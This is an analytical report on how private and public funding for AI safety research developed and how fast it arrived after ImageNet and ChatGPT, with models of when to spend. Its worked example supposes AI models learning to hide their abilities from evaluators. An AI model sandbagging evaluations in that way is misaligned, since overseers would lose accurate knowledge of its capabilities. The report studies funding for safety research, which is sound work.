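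The clearest example of a line of research that faded is the mathematical theory of idealised agents, the speciality of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). FLI funded some of this work in 2015, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records a 2017 grant of $3.75 million over three years. But the powerful systems that developers went on to build were neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and donors found theories developed without reference to such networks less convincing. In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy.

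## Public funding after the deep learning advance of 2012 and after ChatGPT

Most dedicated public funding for AI safety began in 2023, about eight years after the first large round of private grants. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. NSF issued its first call for national AI research institutes seven years after the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. Governments responded faster after ChatGPT, but the difference is much smaller than these two cases suggest, because Britain was announcing a budget, which can happen long before researchers can apply for the money, while NSF was already inviting applications.

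### Federal AI funding after 2012

In autumn 2012, a team from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual contest in which computer programs named the objects in photographs. The team used a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple units. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Researchers in computer vision soon took up the method, but few people outside the field heard about it.

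| Step by the American government | Date | Time since October 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| First national plan for AI research | October 2016 | 4 years |
| First call for NSF's AI institutes | October 2019 | 7 years |
| First institute awards | August 2020 | 7 years 10 months |
| NSF's call for AI safety research | February 2023 | 10 years 4 months |

None of these dates shows when federal AI funding rose. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, before it had a plan. The first seven institutes were due to share about $140 million over five years, which is $28 million a year, or roughly 2.5% of the 2015 figure.

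Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023), in *Spurring Science*, examined 235,692 competitive grants that 45 federal agencies awarded between January 2017 and May 2023, and classed 19,459 as AI grants. The agencies awarded about 3,200 AI grants a year, which consistently made up 8 to 9% of all their grants and about 8% of the money. The launch of the institutes did not visibly change these shares.

If the 2012 result raised AI's share of federal grants, the rise was therefore over by 2017, but there may have been no rise at all. Official budgets don't show which is true, because the government didn't publish a separate figure for civilian AI research until 2019. That figure, a request of almost $1 billion for fiscal year 2020, leaves out defence research, so comparing it with the 2015 total wouldn't show a trend.

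The number of grants could also have stayed steady while the research itself changed a lot. Schoeberl and Dohmen identified AI grants by a commercial database's automatic label, "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". A scientist who wrote rules for recognising faces in 2011 and trained neural networks to do it in 2014 would count as an AI researcher both times. Because American agencies let researchers propose their own projects, money could have moved into deep learning within a year or two without any new programme.

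NSF's institutes were also only part of the federal response, since NSF made fewer than half of the AI grants. The Navy made about 2,300 AI grants, 28% of its total, compared with 13% at NSF and 2% at the National Institutes of Health. Companies received 23% of AI grants but 6% of grants in other fields. The seven-year lag applies to a dedicated civilian programme and is a poor measure of how long American deep learning researchers had to wait for money.

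### Programmes with plans older than ChatGPT

The next table counts calendar months from November 2022. A dash means that the stage didn't apply or has no clear date.

| Programme | Announced | Call opened | First awards | First published tests of AI models | Planned before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF safety programme | 3 | 3 | 11 | – | Yes |
| UK taskforce, now the AI Security Institute | 4 | – | – | 18 | No sign of it |
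| US AI Safety Institute | 12 | – | – | 24 | No sign of it |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 17 | – | – | – | No sign of it |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | 17 | 17 | By 24 | – | In part |
| Alignment Project (UK) | 32 | 32 | 39 | – | No sign of it |

The fastest entry, an NSF call for proposals on 27 February 2023, was not a response to ChatGPT. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a LessWrong post about the call, it followed "a year of negotiation", so the talks must have started about nine months before ChatGPT came out. The call was for research on making AI systems safe when they meet conditions their designers didn't foresee. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a budget of $20 million over two fiscal years, with about nine awards in each. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000, and larger ones, which had to include experiments on an actual system,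 up to $1.5 million.

Some of the money was private. Open Philanthropy, the programme's partner, gave NSF $5 million for it, a quarter of the total.

NSF announced the first awards at the end of October 2023, eight months after the call and five months after the deadline. It gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most concerned machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton project, for example, involved a system that monitors self-driving cars and home robots and intervenes when they are about to do something unsafe. Only two projects clearly concerned AI that generates text or other content. One of these, at Harvard, aimed to develop fail-safes for technologies like ChatGPT. ChatGPT had no part in creating the programme, but it could have influenced the proposals, because applicants had almost six months between its release and the deadline.

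In May 2023 NSF announced $140 million for seven more AI institutes, which it presented as part of a federal effort to address AI's opportunities and risks. NSF usually takes about ten months from call to award, so this competition almost certainly began before ChatGPT's release too. If we dated the government's response from announcements alone, we would mistake two NSF announcements in the first half of 2023 for quick reactions to ChatGPT.

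Safeguarded AI is harder to classify. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that chooses scientists and lets them design research programmes. According to ARIA's *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023), nearly 400 people applied to be its first directors, and the first question on the application form was what they would do with up to £50 million. In September 2023 ARIA chose eight, including David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher from Oxford.

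Dalrymple wanted to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits, backed by mathematical proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that he had spent five years developing this approach, so it began well before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, ARIA committed £59 million over four years, but it might well have done so without ChatGPT.

ARIA's first call for the programme opened on 11 April 2024 and closed on 28 May. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) lists a budget of up to £3.5 million for mathematical theory, with 10 to 16 awards expected. ARIA eventually funded 22 such projects. A later call on practical uses, such as running energy networks, closed on 2 October 2024. Applicants were due to get an answer on 18 November, less than seven weeks later, compared with the six months NSF aims for.

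### What the national institutes paid for

The British taskforce is the clearest case of a government reacting to ChatGPT. Ministers first mentioned it in March 2023, in an update to the country's security and foreign policy. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April, names ChatGPT as an example of the technology the taskforce would work on. The taskforce reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary.

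The government planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for large AI models and on buying AI for public services, and expected the first trials in those services within six months. It wanted to make British AI safe and competitive, and to encourage organisations to adopt it. Counting the whole sum as safety funding would therefore include some spending meant to speed AI up.

Safety became the taskforce's main purpose over the next few months. After the government hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its own staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and it published its first results in May 2024. University researchers couldn't apply for the money that paid for this safety research.

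Researchers had to wait for separate grants. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, UK AISI announced a programme on protecting society from AI failures, for example in hospitals and financial markets. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. A larger fund, the Alignment Project, followed on 30 July 2025 to support research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million.

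The project made its first awards on 20 February 2026, by which time it had more than £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports grants to about 60 projects in eight countries, which works out to an average of about £450,000. The awards came less than seven months after the call, so more than 32 of the 39 months since ChatGPT had passed before anyone could apply. If these projects take as long to produce a first paper as the average NIH grant described earlier, the first papers will appear in mid-2027, though computer scientists usually publish faster than that.

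The Alignment Project's money isn't all public either. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds as supporters. AI companies are helping to pay for research on whether people can control the companies' products, so researchers who hope for another grant have a reason not to offend them. The Human Genome Project's ethics budget raised a similar worry. The risk may be smaller here, because a government institute leads the project and several funders share the cost.

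The American government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the British summit. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and technical standards. The institute had about $10 million in 2024. In November 2024 it published its first test of a leading model, which it carried out with the British institute. Like its British counterpart, it mostly tested models and wrote guidance instead of funding outside research.

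In April 2024, Canada promised C$50 million (about $36.5 million) for an institute, which it opened that November. The institute also supports the Alignment Project, so adding its whole budget to the British fund would count some money twice.

### Why the second response was faster

ChatGPT was much easier for politicians to notice than the ImageNet result, because understanding that result required some knowledge of computer vision, whereas anyone could type a question into ChatGPT. The British Cabinet discussed AI in the week before the £100 million announcement. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model that had already impressed specialists, became available to selected users in June 2020. No government set up a safety institute in response, so technical progress alone evidently wasn't enough. Counting from GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT would lengthen the lag to the British funding from five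 months to 34.

Ministers could then act outside the normal grant cycle. They modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and committed the money before they had appointed a chair or any outside scientist had reviewed a research plan. Sunak stressed the taskforce's "authority and agility" in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Acting outside the grant cycle probably explains most of the difference in how long the announcements took. It also explains why the taskforce's original purpose was so broad, since nobody had to propose specific research to get the money.

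The AI safety field mattered more once governments had to hire people and choose projects. The British institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The Alignment Project's advisory board includes the head of Redwood Research, which philanthropists had supported since 2021. Preparation also helped NSF, which had a philanthropic partner and a year of negotiation behind it, so its call for proposals was almost ready when ChatGPT appeared, although this was partly luck. The effect of these researchers is hard to separate from that of public attention, because the field and public attention had both grown since 2012.

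The two responses differ less in speed when both are measured to the same milestone, the first awards to outside researchers from a dedicated programme. Those awards came 94 months after the ImageNet result. After ChatGPT, they took up to 24 months if Safeguarded AI counts as a dedicated programme, and 39 months if only the Alignment Project does. The second response was therefore roughly two to four times as fast. Comparing the British announcement with NSF's first institute call would make it about 17 times as fast.

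Even this comparison is imperfect, because the institutes that followed ImageNet were American and mainly meant to advance and apply AI, while the British programmes were about safety. NSF issued its first call for safety research more than a decade after 2012.

### Whether governments overtook philanthropists in 2023

The dataset of AI safety funding discussed earlier shows government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023. This is true of the money governments announced that year, which totalled about $140 million. The taskforce accounted for about $125 million (£100 million) and the public part of NSF's programme for $15 million. The narrowest 2023 figures given earlier for Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund total about $104 million, some of it for other causes.

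The order reverses for grants to safety researchers. NSF awarded $10.9 million in 2023, partly with Open Philanthropy's money, and Open Philanthropy's technical grants alone were four times as large. The British taskforce had no grant programme for outside researchers, and Safeguarded AI had not opened its first call.

The taskforce and Safeguarded AI also make up almost 60% of the $339 million of government money in the dataset. The taskforce's amount was a start-up budget with several purposes, and Safeguarded AI's was a four-year plan that ARIA has since changed, so neither is comparable with a grant that a foundation has already paid.

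The figures also err in the opposite direction, by undercounting public funding. Public agencies had long supported safety research through ordinary grants that don't mention AI safety. By 2020, five of six large public funders were favouring research on bias and on explaining how models work. If only 2% of the roughly 3,200 federal AI grants each year dealt with safety, that would be 64 a year, almost six times as many as NSF's dedicated programme made in its first round. The 2% is only an illustration, but a full count of such grants could put public funding ahead well before 2023.

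Governments probably did not overtake philanthropists in dedicated safety grants in 2023, and nobody has measured the broader total well enough to say when, or whether, they did so there. The trend since 2023 is clearer, because Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 alone exceed all the government money in the dataset.

### Reversals and new commitments in 2025 and 2026

Governments also changed course quickly. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI safety. Later that year the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would no longer work on bias. It continued to support safety research, however, and launched the Alignment Project five months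 later.

NSF's dedicated safety programme covered only the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, and the agency has archived the call. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's total budget for 2026 by more than half. Congress refused most of the cut, but by July 2026 NSF had still made far fewer awards than usual, a fall that affects every science. A researcher who applies for an ordinary NSF grant to study AI safety is now much less likely to get one.

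AI improved faster than ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA had planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a nonprofit that would develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. When a colleague suggested stopping immediately, he and ARIA's chief executive quickly agreed.

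Cancelling was probably sensible if Dalrymple was right about the companies. Part of the plan became unnecessary in the 19 months between the programme's first call and the cancellation, and a slower funder might have spent the £18 million anyway. ARIA redirected the programme towards mathematical tools for checking software, especially for cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* describes a call for teams to test whether AI can make such checking practical at scale, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team and a cut-off on 31 October 2026. Dalrymple has since moved to an advisory role.

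In February 2026 the government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. But UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

In October 2026, however, the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing AI systems, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in important computer systems. Of this £415 million, only the institute's £120 million, or 29%, is mainly for studying the risks of AI itself. Most of the rest is for using AI against other threats or protecting systems that attackers might target.

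ChatGPT's release is no longer the obvious starting point for measuring how long such commitments take. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the £120 million package to security incidents in recent months during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On that reading, the announcement came within a few months. The Treasury hasn't said how much of the money will go to outside researchers. The full package is worth about $161 million, less than half of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone.

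## Whether earlier funding of safety and governance research closes the gap

Research can arrive too late even when the funding lag is short. After a quick announcement like Britain's £120 million, researchers still have to win grants, hire staff and do the work while AI keeps improving. Earlier funding probably helps, mainly by training people and supporting organisations that can respond quickly. The case for early funding of detailed research on future systems is weaker, and nobody has measured how much either kind of early funding improves safety.

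### How to calculate the gap

The gap is the date on which usable research exists minus the date on which the capability arrives:

gap = start date + time for all the stages − arrival date

The gap is positive if the research is late and negative if it is ready beforehand. The stages run from a funder's call for proposals to the first results, with any overlap counted once.

Measuring the gap requires defining when research becomes usable and when a capability arrives. Research is usable when someone can act on it, for example when a company can run a test for a dangerous ability or a regulator can adopt a draft standard. A capability's arrival could be dated to when a company first sees it in the laboratory or to when the public gets it, perhaps months later. Usable research doesn't guarantee protection. Specific proposals on genetic discrimination existed by 1995, 13 years before the United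 States passed a broad law against it.

Suppose an agency opens a call on 1 January 2027 for ways to detect AI models that hide their abilities. The agency takes ten months to make the awards, the winners take three months to hire staff, and the research takes five. Usable results arrive 18 months after the call, on 1 July 2028. If models become good at hiding their abilities on 1 January 2029, the gap is minus six months, because the results arrived six months earlier.

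Suppose AI progress doubles in speed but the agency's procedures stay the same. The capability then arrives on 1 January 2028, and the research is six months late instead of six months early.

The agency can shrink the gap by starting earlier, shortening a stage, or keeping trained people ready to begin at once. The table shows each option in months.

| What the agency does | Time from January 2027 to results | Gap if the capability takes 24 months | Gap if it takes 12 months |
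|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a call in January 2027 | 18 | −6 | +6 |
| Opened the same call a year earlier | 6 | −18 | −6 |
| Makes awards in two months instead of ten | 10 | −14 | −2 |
| Already pays a trained team | 5 | −19 | −7 |

The trained team does best because it skips the call, the review and the hiring. AI tools could also speed up the research, but if they halved the five months it takes and changed nothing else, the results would still come three and a half months late in the faster case. If the agency first had to train people for two years, the results would come two and a half years late.

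### How fast AI was improving in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the newer rate, the best score would rise 21 points during an 18-month grant process, compared with 9 points at the older rate.

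Recent progress has been faster still. On 9 May 2025, the best model was OpenAI's o3, with a score of 147. If a funder had opened a call that day, results would have arrived 18 months later, on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. That 27-point difference is about as large as the one between GPT-4 (March 2023) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend but caution that it is only one data point.

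METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar estimate for Anthropic after its staff spent 11 weeks there interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

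These differences determine whether the invented agency's research arrives in time. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, a capability that was 24 months away arrives in about 17, and the research is roughly a month late. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the data are analysed. The research would be nearly four months early at the low end and almost ten months late at the high end.

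Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and, by Lorica's account, saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. A funder who plans for the pace of 2025 therefore takes a considerable risk.

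Funders still can't predict from an index score when a particular danger will arrive. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested the two highest-scoring models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model might become able to hide its abilities well before or well after it can do an office job.

### The case for early money

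In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should do different kinds of work to reduce risks to humanity's survival. He first argued that there is reason to wait because people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later learn that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway.

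But several kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Correcting a mistaken plan sooner saves more effort, and early training is useful for more years. An hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding many researchers at the end can't make up for lost years. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

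Ord thought that specific research could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than later, while early recruiting or a better plan could be worth ten times as much. His argument therefore supports fellowships and research centres more than detailed work on machines nobody has built. It is consistent with the early AI grants, whose lasting results were mostly organisations and trained people.

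However, Ord wrote when the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If it comes much sooner, recruiting has less time to produce results, and researchers can already study systems similar to the ones that worry them. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that the people preparing for it should plan their combined work around that uncertainty.

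After Ord wrote his essay, his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt persuaded him of another reason to do specific research early. If a danger arrives soon, few people will have worked on it, so each extra person makes more difference. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort. Under this assumption, going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one more researcher helps about 100 times as much in the smaller field.

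Cotton-Barratt compared work for a world in which human-level AI comes within 20 years with work for a world in which it comes 20 to 70 years from now:

relative value = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × ratio of total effort

The first two ratios divide the figure for early AI by the figure for later AI. The third divides later by early, because a problem that will receive ten times as much effort gains only a tenth as much from one more hour. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, and their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though the researchers thought early AI less than a quarter as likely.

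In a second calculation, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work done now attracts more work later and that this growth continues until AI arrives. That reversed the result, making work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier AI. He thought the true figure lay between the two results.

The inputs are so uncertain that multiplying the lowest guess for each ratio in the first calculation gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. Even so, a fairly unlikely early danger can deserve substantial money. Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid such work because it will probably look like a waste afterwards. Someone who prepares for a 1% chance will seem to have been wrong 99 times out of 100.

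### How much to spend each year

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate how quickly donors should spend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Cook and Corlouer imagined a single funder with $4 billion who divides it each year between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings, to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. In their model, that chance barely rises with the first preparations, then rises steeply with further preparation, and eventually levels off.

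The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were then spending at most about 3% a year. Compared with spending a constant 4%, the best spending schedule raised the funder's chance of success by 39% in relative terms when safety was of medium difficulty and AGI was expected by 2030. The improvement was less than 2% when safety was hard and AGI was expected by 2050. In that case the funder does better to save at first, because small sums do little to raise the chance of success.

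Much of the case for early spending comes from diminishing returns within each year. Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling a year's research budget yields only 23% more research. On that assumption, $1 million a year for ten years buys about five times as much research as $10 million spent in a single year at the last moment, ignoring interest and research that goes out of date. But if Ord is right that early research on specific problems may be worth less than a tenth as much as later research, waiting could still be better.

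The percentages depend heavily on guesses. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes estimating some of them. It also leaves out most research that the funder doesn't pay for, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI comes soon.

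One commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2% yearly allowance for disasters unrelated to AI was far too high. A lower allowance would favour saving. The commenter also found it strange that the heaviest spending could begin after the year in which AGI was most likely to arrive.

Another weakness is that Cook and Corlouer assumed savings would grow by about 20% a year at first. They estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money, had $32.3 billion. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days after they published. Savings can be lost before anyone spends them, which strengthens the case for spending sooner, or at least for not relying on one donor's fortune.

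Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that safety knowledge gained early protects every later model. In Gan's main scenario, AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that to 51%. The reduction comes from the extra research as well as its timing. The 75% is forecasters' judgement, not a measurement.

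### The case for waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known reason to doubt early action in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought cars' most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

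A funder who had trusted that commission would have studied the wrong danger. But Collingridge wanted people to watch for mistakes and prefer decisions they could easily reverse, not to wait. A research grant is much easier to abandon than a law or an industry, so his dilemma is a better argument against strict early rules than against early research. It also supports funding tests, incident reports and people who can change their minds as the technology develops.

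Researchers may also study designs nobody builds, as happened with much of the mathematical theory of idealised agents. Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI doesn't come until 2050, only 1% to 30% of the research on the language models of 2022 will still be useful. Over those 28 years, the research would lose about 4% to 15% of its value each year. They got a slower decline because they mistakenly divided by 38 years. Their model assumes that safety research as a whole loses only 3% a year, which may be too optimistic, and a faster decline would make early research less valuable.

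Early projects can still be worthwhile if they mainly produce skills and people. Ord made an exception for specific research that shows whether a risk is credible, attracts academics or helps a movement raise money. Someone who spent 2015 on a theory that failed might still have been able to work on language models in 2022. This argument is weaker when the skills don't transfer, because funders then also have to pay a switching cost.

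The shortage of able researchers is a more practical reason to wait. Cook and Corlouer noted in 2022 that funders lacked people who could judge proposals and had too few large, promising projects. Coefficient Giving says that AI progress has since greatly increased the number of qualified people interested in safety and given them useful new tools. A donor who saved money in 2018 could therefore have hired from a larger pool in 2025.

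But some of those people were ready because someone had paid to train them. Coefficient Giving has funded scholarships and career-change grants, and it supports BlueDot Impact, whose online courses had enrolled more than 4,500 people by October 2025. A shortage of researchers is therefore a good reason to delay large project grants, but not to delay training. The pandemic programme Fast Grants showed that quick funding works best when qualified people can start immediately.

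Safety work can also make AI more capable. Training models on human judgements of their answers, for example, began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into commercial products. If a grant produces safety results 12 months sooner but also brings the dangerous capability forward by three months, the gap shrinks by only nine months. If the grant brings the capability forward by more than 12 months, the gap grows. Cook and Corlouer add that large safety budgets may draw attention to AI and encourage companies to invest in it.

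Funders can reduce this risk by supporting work with little commercial use, such as research on regulation or tests for dangerous abilities. Companies also spend so much on AI that most grants probably bring new capabilities forward very little. But a single useful method can have a large effect even if it cost little to develop, and the AI Futures Project, which Gan cites, warns that safety research can be hard to tell apart from capability research. This risk seems the most serious reason for caution, because it is the only one that could make early funding worse than none.

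### Why the effect is hard to prove

The value of extra time depends on how much safety researchers can achieve with it, which is unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a scenario in which a government limits the monthly risk of catastrophe but allows AI development to run no more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule of 18 months. Researchers must then reduce the danger from the final model by a factor of about 57, which takes almost six halvings. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take at least 17.2 months.

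That fits within the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, the work would take more than 34 months, and it would be impossible to keep both promises. Nobody has measured how productive the research actually is. Gan also notes that later research may be more productive, but waiting for it leaves models released in the meantime unprotected.

Researchers can't directly measure what early funding achieved because they can't observe how the same field would have developed if the money had come later. The number of AI safety researchers grew after the first large round of private grants in 2015, but AI also became far more capable and famous, which could have attracted people even without the grants.

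Funders also choose fields that look promising. If a donor supports five safety problems that are close to a solution and ignores five hopeless ones, the funded problems will get solved sooner even if the money achieves nothing. The choice of problems can also make funding look less effective than it is, because a donor who picks neglected, difficult problems could do a lot of good and still have worse results than one who picks easy problems.

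Coefficient Giving's list of successes includes Cybench, a set of computer security tasks that evaluators use to test leading models before their release. The grant behind it may well have mattered, but the list doesn't show whether someone else would have built a similar test a few months later, or how many grants with the same aim failed.

### Studies that could test it

A funder could test the effect of early funding by choosing a group of good proposals, funding a random half now and the rest a year later, and recording when each project produced something usable. If the early group finished 12 months sooner on average, early funding brought the research forward by the full year. If both groups finished at the same time on average, the researchers who had to wait had probably found other money or hadn't needed it.

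Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If finishing times had a standard deviation of 12 months, the funder would need about 140 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-month difference. A programme with 60 awards, about as many as Britain's Alignment Project made, could reliably detect only a difference of about nine months or more. Funders with too little money already delay good projects, and choosing which ones to delay by lot would at least teach them something, even if delaying useful safety research for a trial may seem irresponsible.

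Researchers could run a cheaper test on past grants by comparing applicants who scored just above a funding cutoff with those just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike. For NIH grants, they would need the agency's data on rejected proposals, preferably from before it dropped strict cutoffs in 2026.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 created a natural experiment, because its Future Fund had paid some AI safety groups but still owed money to others. Whether a group had been paid probably depended mostly on things other than how promising its field was. A researcher could compare what the two sets of groups had produced by 2025. ChatGPT's release, also in November 2022, would affect both sets, so it wouldn't bias the comparison. But the sample would be small, other donors rescued some groups, and some of those already paid feared they would have to return the money.

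These studies all compare individual projects or organisations, so none would show whether a whole field was better prepared. To test that, an independent panel could list foreseeable dangers from AI each year, before funders choose what to support. For each danger, the panel would define what counts as usable research and what counts as the arrival of the capability that creates the danger. Years later, assessors who didn't know which subjects had received early money would date both events and calculate the gap between them.

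Researchers could then compare dangers whose research was funded with unfunded ones that started with similar numbers of papers and similar interest from companies, much as Jin and colleagues matched prizewinning topics with others. The comparison would be much stronger if a funder chose at random between closely matched subjects. The panel would also have to record AI companies' own research, or a subject could appear to have succeeded without funding when a company had paid for it.
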